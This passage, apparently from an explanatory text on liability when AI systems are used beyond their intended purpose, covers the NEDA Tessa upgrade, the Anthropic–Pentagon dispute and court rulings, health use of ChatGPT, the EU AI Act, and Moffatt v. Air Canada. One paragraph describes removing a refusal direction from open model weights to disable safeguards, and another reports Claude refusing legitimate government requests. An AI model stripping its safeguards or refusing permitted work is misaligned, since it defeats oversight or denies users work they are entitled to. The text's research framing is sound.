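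Cass's chief executive told NPR that NEDA's contract covered the upgrade. NEDA's chief executive said nobody had told the charity about the change, and that the charity would not have approved it. These statements could both be true, since a contract may permit upgrades without requiring the supplier to announce each one.

NEDA could have asked for a contract that fixed the version of Tessa and required NEDA's consent to any change. It could also have sent Tessa the same test questions every week, including several about losing weight. A system made of prepared replies should give recognisable answers, so a new answer would have been a warning even if it sounded sensible.

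### Anthropic's usage restrictions and the US defence department

A customer may also reject the developer's limits on use. US defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. In negotiations over a new deployment, the Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

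The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the reasons Anthropic gave. Anthropic considered autonomous warfare beyond what Claude could do reliably, given how serious a mistake could be. This is an argument about intended context, like the one for restricting a retinal model to one camera. On surveillance, Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more information than the user intended, but its main argument was that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible, a problem that better test results would not solve.

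The Department objected to a private supplier having a veto over lawful military operations. Its under secretary, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had offered exceptions only if the Department called to ask for one in real time. He also said an Anthropic executive's questions about the use of Claude in an operation abroad had raised doubts about whether the software would keep working. Anthropic had told the Department it did not object to that use.

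Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept the clause. Anthropic refused, and in March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both designations in separate courts, with opposite results.

On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had not given it the required chance to respond, and had misapplied a law aimed at sabotage by an adversary. The court also noted that the Department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate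 a product and does not require hostile intent. The majority found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's views.

The courts also described the limit differently. The California court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic can't see the Department's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model after delivery. The appeals court looked at how Anthropic trains each new version. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that a defence system might therefore fail to respond when needed. The majority cited requests from government users that Claude had refused. In the incident that the California order describes,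 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem.

Both descriptions can be accurate, because one concerns the model already delivered and the other concerns its replacements. The Department tests each new model before approving it for operations. This testing could reveal many unwanted refusals, but no test covers every situation that might arise in an operation. A contract could partly address the problem by stating which limits the supplier may train into the model and requiring the supplier to disclose changes.

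Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The exclusion under the second law remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use this law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, made a similar objection. If the ruling stands, defence suppliers have a reason to leave limits out of their contracts, including limits based on poor test results.

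### Health questions and emotional support

General assistants are built for so many tasks that users can easily move into one where mistakes are serious. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored medical advice without the involvement of a licensed professional, but people often ask for health advice. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified 5.7% of messages as concerning health, fitness, beauty or self-care, and 1.9% as concerning relationships and personal reflection. ChatGPT then received 2.5 billion messages a day, so those shares come to about 140 million and 48 million daily messages. The first category includes exercise plans and skin care, so only part of it is medical.

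A small percentage of users can also amount to many serious cases. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure.

A developer can't reasonably call use on this scale unforeseeable. It could make the model refuse all health questions, but a person with no doctor to ask, or someone in distress late at night, might be worse off after a refusal. Alternatively, it could include this use in the model's intended context and test the model for it. OpenAI moved partly in this direction in January 2026 with ChatGPT Health, a separate space for health conversations, which it says is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. That boundary is hard to maintain, because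 a user who uploads blood-test results and asks what they mean may well treat the answer as a diagnosis.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can check each request, change what the model refuses and close accounts. It loses this control when it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computer, where the developer can't see requests or withdraw the copy. They also choose the system prompt and can leave out any classifier the developer supplied.

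Refusals trained into a model's weights can be fairly easy to remove. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models. In each, they compared activations on harmful and harmless requests and found a single direction in the activations closely tied to refusing. When they removed that direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities. The edit requires access to the activations or weights, which anyone with a downloaded copy of the model has. A refusal that only keeps a model to one task may be just as easy to remove, though the study did not test this.

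A licence can still prohibit a use, but the developer may be unable to enforce it. Meta's licence for its Llama models barred military applications, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a military intelligence tool from an early Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorised, but it had no way to switch the tool off, and a lawsuit would have been impractical. Days later Meta announced an exception to the ban for US defence agencies and their contractors.

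Published weights also help a careful deployer, because nobody can change a downloaded model remotely. A charity that had tested one could keep running exactly that version, but it would then be responsible for the gates, the monitoring and any updates.

### Articles 25 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act ties responsibility to what each organisation does with a system. Under Article 25, a deployer or other company takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

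- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It makes a substantial modification, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose the telephone company starts using its billing assistant to decide which customers are creditworthy enough for a contract. Credit assessment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company would become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to document and test it for the new purpose. The original supplier would normally have to cooperate and provide technical information, but it would not have to hand over documentation if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

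A substantial modification is one that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or changes the assessed purpose. If a provider plans for local training, as Epic does with its sepsis model, a hospital that follows the plan may not become the provider. A hospital that extends the model to a different disease probably would.

Article 26 covers deployers that keep to the original purpose. They must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Where they control the input data, they must also make sure the data suit the system's purpose. Another provision bars police from taking a decision that legally harms a person based solely on the output of a system that identifies people from recorded images. In cases like Osorio's, this would make the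 lead-only rule law instead of department policy.

Like the other high-risk duties, the deployer's duties under Article 26 do not apply yet. They also don't cover someone who privately asks a chatbot about a rash, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

### Off-label use of medical software

US law generally lets doctors use a legally marketed medical device for a condition or patient not covered by its label if they judge it appropriate. This is called off-label use. The FDA controls what the maker may claim about the device, and the maker may not promote off-label use. The doctor can be liable for malpractice if the decision falls below the accepted standard of care.

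Off-label use can benefit patients. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, tried LumineticsCore in a randomised trial with 164 patients aged 8 to 21, all below the label's minimum age. Everyone in the automated-exam group completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye-care provider. The trial was a supervised study, but it measured whether patients got an exam, so it is weaker evidence about how accurately the software detects disease in this age group.

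A doctor who decides alone to use a model outside its intended context has less evidence than one who prescribes a drug for an unapproved use. The doctor prescribing the drug may find published studies of that use and can watch the patient's response. When a retinal model is used on an untested camera, a wrong "no disease" result looks the same as a correct one. A software maker can also build the limit into the product, for example by having the program check the patient's age, which a drug maker can't do with a pill. A maker who leaves out an easy check has less reason to put the whole responsibility on the doctor.

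### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

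Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. In February 2024 it held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was reliable and another was not. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

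The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot's proper scope was hardly at issue, because it was meant to answer questions about fares. But the reasoning would make it hard for the telephone company to rely on small print under the chat window. A customer who gets a clear answer about a refund has no practical way to tell whether the company had tested the chatbot on that question.

### Whether limits and supervisors mainly shift blame

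The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest human often takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator similarly takes the moral and legal blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, where the pilots had to take over suddenly from an automated system.

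The Uber crash fits this description quite well. In 2019, prosecutors decided they had no basis for criminal charges against the company, although the NTSB criticised its safety practices. The safety operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

A usage policy can serve the same purpose. In 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In November OpenAI replied that the harm was caused at least partly by his misuse of the product. OpenAI's terms require minors to have parental consent and forbid users to get around the safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The terms may be reasonable, but a company can hardly expect them to restrain a teenager in distress. They are better evidence of what OpenAI foresaw than of whether it prevented it.

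If nobody has stated a limit on how a model may be used, nobody can be held to one. Osorio's lawyers can point to a department policy that the detective allegedly ignored, but the police department in Reno, Nevada, had no policy on face recognition when an officer arrested Jason Killinger in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. A casino's face-recognition system had mistaken Killinger for a man the casino had banned, and the officer arrested him although he was carrying identification in his own name. The officer had called his supervisor, who told him to make the arrest, yet in a deposition in January 2026 the officer took full responsibility. The lack of a policy did not protect the officer, and it made the department's own failure harder to identify.

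The Autopilot record supports part of each argument. Tesla cited the driver's duty to pay attention, and the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee. But the manual described which roads were suitable, and the NTSB used that description as a standard when it criticised the software. If Tesla had never said where Autosteer was meant to work, investigators would have found it harder to show that the company let drivers use it elsewhere.

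A limit is therefore more than a way to shift blame if the person it binds can comply with it and whoever wrote it uses the controls they have. A detective can check where a suspect was on the day of a crime. McGee could have watched the road, but Tesla could have predicted that some drivers wouldn't, and it had a technical means of reducing the consequences. Moffatt didn't have the information and had no control over the chatbot.

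The same test applies to human reviewers. If the telephone company's clerks don't have time to check a late fee, making them answerable for wrong refunds gives them responsibility without the means to exercise it. Unless the company allows more time for replies about late fees and doesn't penalise clerks for slowness, its managers should answer for the wrong refunds the clerks miss.
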